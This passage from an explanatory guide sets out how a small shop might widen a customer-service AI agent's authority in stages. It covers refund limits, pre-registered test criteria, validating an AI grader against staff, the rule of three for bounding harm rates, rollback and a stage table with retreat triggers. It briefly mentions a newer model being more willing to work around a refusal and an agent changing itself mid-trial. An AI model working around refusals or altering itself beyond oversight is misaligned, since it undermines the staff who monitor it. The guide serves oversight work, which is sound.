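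None of the shop's most useful actions meets all three conditions. Refunds are frequent, and code can check the amount and the card, but the shop may not get the money back. A low limit on each refund is a reasonable substitute for reversibility because it caps the loss. The shop can also make some actions more reversible, for example by disabling an account and erasing it after 30 days instead of deleting it immediately.

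Zhao and colleagues would test the agent in stages before letting it act alone. It first works on past cases, then observes live ones without changing anything, and then acts under supervision. Each test supports only a limited claim. For example, handling old tickets well doesn't show how customers will respond to the agent's replies.

They also list six questions that a team should answer before raising an agent's authority. For a proposal to let the shop's agent issue refunds up to $150 without staff approval, the answers might be:

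1. What evidence supports the agent's claims? The ticket, and one order belonging to that customer.
2. Which tools can it call? Those in the refund profile.
3. Which calls change something? Refunds and replies.
4. How does it show that it's unsure? It asks the customer which order they mean, or passes the ticket to staff.
5. What confirms the result, and what triggers a reversal? The payment system's refund number confirms it, and a set number of wrong refunds restores staff approval.
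6. Which kind of test supports the change? Live refund requests between $100 and $150 that staff have reviewed.

### Writing the criteria before seeing the results

If the shop decides what counts as success after seeing the results, it can explain away nearly any failure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a stricter method for agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools. The method also works for changes that people make. The team first decides what to measure, how much improvement to require and how much deterioration to tolerate. It then freezes the new version and tests it on fresh cases.

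The result can be pass, fail or inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the old version stays. Some requirements are separate from the score, so an agent that answers tickets faster still fails if it needs access it shouldn't have.

The cases must be fresh because an agent can do well on examples that its developers used to improve it. If the shop changes the prompt after reading 200 test tickets, it needs different tickets to test the new prompt.

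The grader needs testing too. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed changes, in which each change had an even chance of being harmful. When the grader overrated changes enough to make harmful ones look beneficial, a team that trusted it accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the series. A team using Lonkar's method, which also compares the grader with a trusted procedure on separate cases, accepted no harmful changes. But with 5,000 cases in each sample, it also rejected about a third of the beneficial ones.

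The simulation involved no real agent, and the trusting team failed because of how generous Lonkar made the grader. Even so, if the shop uses an AI model to grade refunds, staff should grade a random sample themselves and compare their grades with the model's.

Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the shop accepts an update if it is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version at spotting false claims. After ten updates, the agent could be ten points worse without having failed a test. Lonkar would compare each version with a fixed reference. If the team replaces the reference, it has to test the new one against the old one and add the loss allowed in that test to the total allowed loss.

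### What 3,000 harmless actions prove

Suppose the agent has taken 3,000 actions and none caused harm. If each action has the same chance p of being harmful, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n actions is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the shop finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small p is roughly:

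p = 3/n

If an agent has taken 3,000 actions and none were harmful, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful actions at about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but this record can't rule out one harmful action in every 1,200.

Whether that's good enough depends on the loss. By the cost rule, staff review stops paying for itself when p × k × L, the loss it prevents per action, is less than its cost, c. Replacing p with 3/n gives the number of harmless actions the shop should see before it drops the review:

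n = 3 × k × L / c

If staff catch 60% of harmful actions and a review costs 25 cents, the numbers are:

| Loss from one harmful action | Harmless actions needed |
|---|---|
| $100 | 720 |
| $150 | 1,080 |
| $1,000 | 7,200 |
| $50,000 | 360,000 |

A small shop can collect enough evidence about $150 refunds, but not about anything that could cost it $50,000.

The rule is easy to misuse. While staff still approve refunds, the shop has to count the harmful requests they refuse, because nobody will refuse them once staff approval ends. The shop also has to notice wrong refunds when they happen. If it discovers only half of them, a clean record of 3,000 limits the true rate to about 1 in 500.

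Actions are often less independent than they look. If 3,000 tool calls come from 300 tickets, and the calls within a ticket tend to be right or wrong together, the shop should count them as 300 cases, which makes the limit 1 in 100. Lonkar makes the same point about test cases from a single user or session.

The shop also can't keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run. If the true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 actions has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of ten such runs is clean is about 40%. The shop should therefore decide beforehand which actions will count. If one of the 3,000 turns out to be harmful, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1 in 630.

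Finally, a clean record says little about future attackers, so the shop should keep its daily total on refunds however long the record becomes.

### New tools, new models and the way back

The 3,000 actions are evidence only about one agent with particular tools, instructions and data. Zhao and colleagues would withdraw an agent's extra authority when any of these changes materially, and OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different environment. The same applies when the agent gets a better model, which may make fewer mistakes overall but be more willing to work around a refusal.

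Starting over after every update would be too expensive, so the amount of retesting should depend on the size of the change. If the shop only rewords the greeting in its replies, a few test tickets are enough. If it replaces the model, it can run old tickets through a test copy of its systems overnight. Code can compare the refunds and the orders opened, while staff read a sample of the replies.

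The new version should first handle a small share of live tickets, which software teams call a canary release. Lonkar recommends setting a stop condition in advance and naming someone with the authority to apply it. The agent must not change itself during the trial, because the team would then be observing a version it had never tested.

The shop should also practice rolling back to the earlier version, because restoring an old prompt may fail if the new version has changed the format of stored data or depends on a newer tool. It should also plan what to tell customers affected by emails or refunds that it can't take back.

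Reducing an agent's freedom can require less evidence than increasing it. The shop would lose some staff time by restoring staff approval unnecessarily, but the wrong refunds would continue while it waited for certainty.

### A stage plan for the shop's agent

| Stage and new freedom | Control added | Evidence required first | Trigger for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works through old tickets on a test copy | Gates on exports, deletions, refunds and address changes; a log of every tool call; a network limited to the services its tools use | None | A forbidden test call gets through |
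| 2. Drafts replies to live tickets | Draft-only profile | The gates block every forbidden test call, the log contains each one, and staff have practised stopping the agent | The agent opens another customer's order |
| 3. Sends replies and issues refunds up to $100 | Refund profile with expiring grants; a rule against opening one customer's order and replying to another; nightly comparison with the payment system | 1,000 drafts, none of which reveals another customer's data | More than four wrong refunds in 1,000, or any refund without a gate decision |
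| 4. Changes addresses and requests deletions | Account profile; customers confirm address changes and staff approve deletions | The right account in 300 varied test tickets involving similar customers | A change to the wrong account |
| 5. Issues refunds up to $150 without approval | Weekly staff check of a random sample | 1,080 requests between $100 and $150, none of them harmful | More than two wrong refunds in 1,000 |
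| 6. Opens customers' attachments | Sandbox without network access | A test script in the sandbox can't reach a forbidden file or address | The test script succeeds after an update |

Retreating normally means going back one stage. If a control has failed, for example because a refund has no gate decision, the agent should stop until somebody finds the cause.

The numbers use the same illustrative prices as before. If checking a draft costs $2 in staff time, staff catch 60% of leaks and a leak costs $1,000, the formula gives a requirement of 900 harmless drafts, rounded up to 1,000 in the table. The limits on wrong refunds in stages 3 and 5 are roughly the rates at which staff approval would again save as much as it costs.

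A shop with 50 tickets a day would finish stage 2 in about 20 working days. If it gets five refund requests a day between $100 and $150, collecting the evidence for stage 5 would take 216 working days. The shop might reasonably decide that approving those requests itself is less work.

This plan sets no end date for staff approval of deletions. If customers ask for one deletion a week, reaching 3,000 harmless deletions would take about 58 years.
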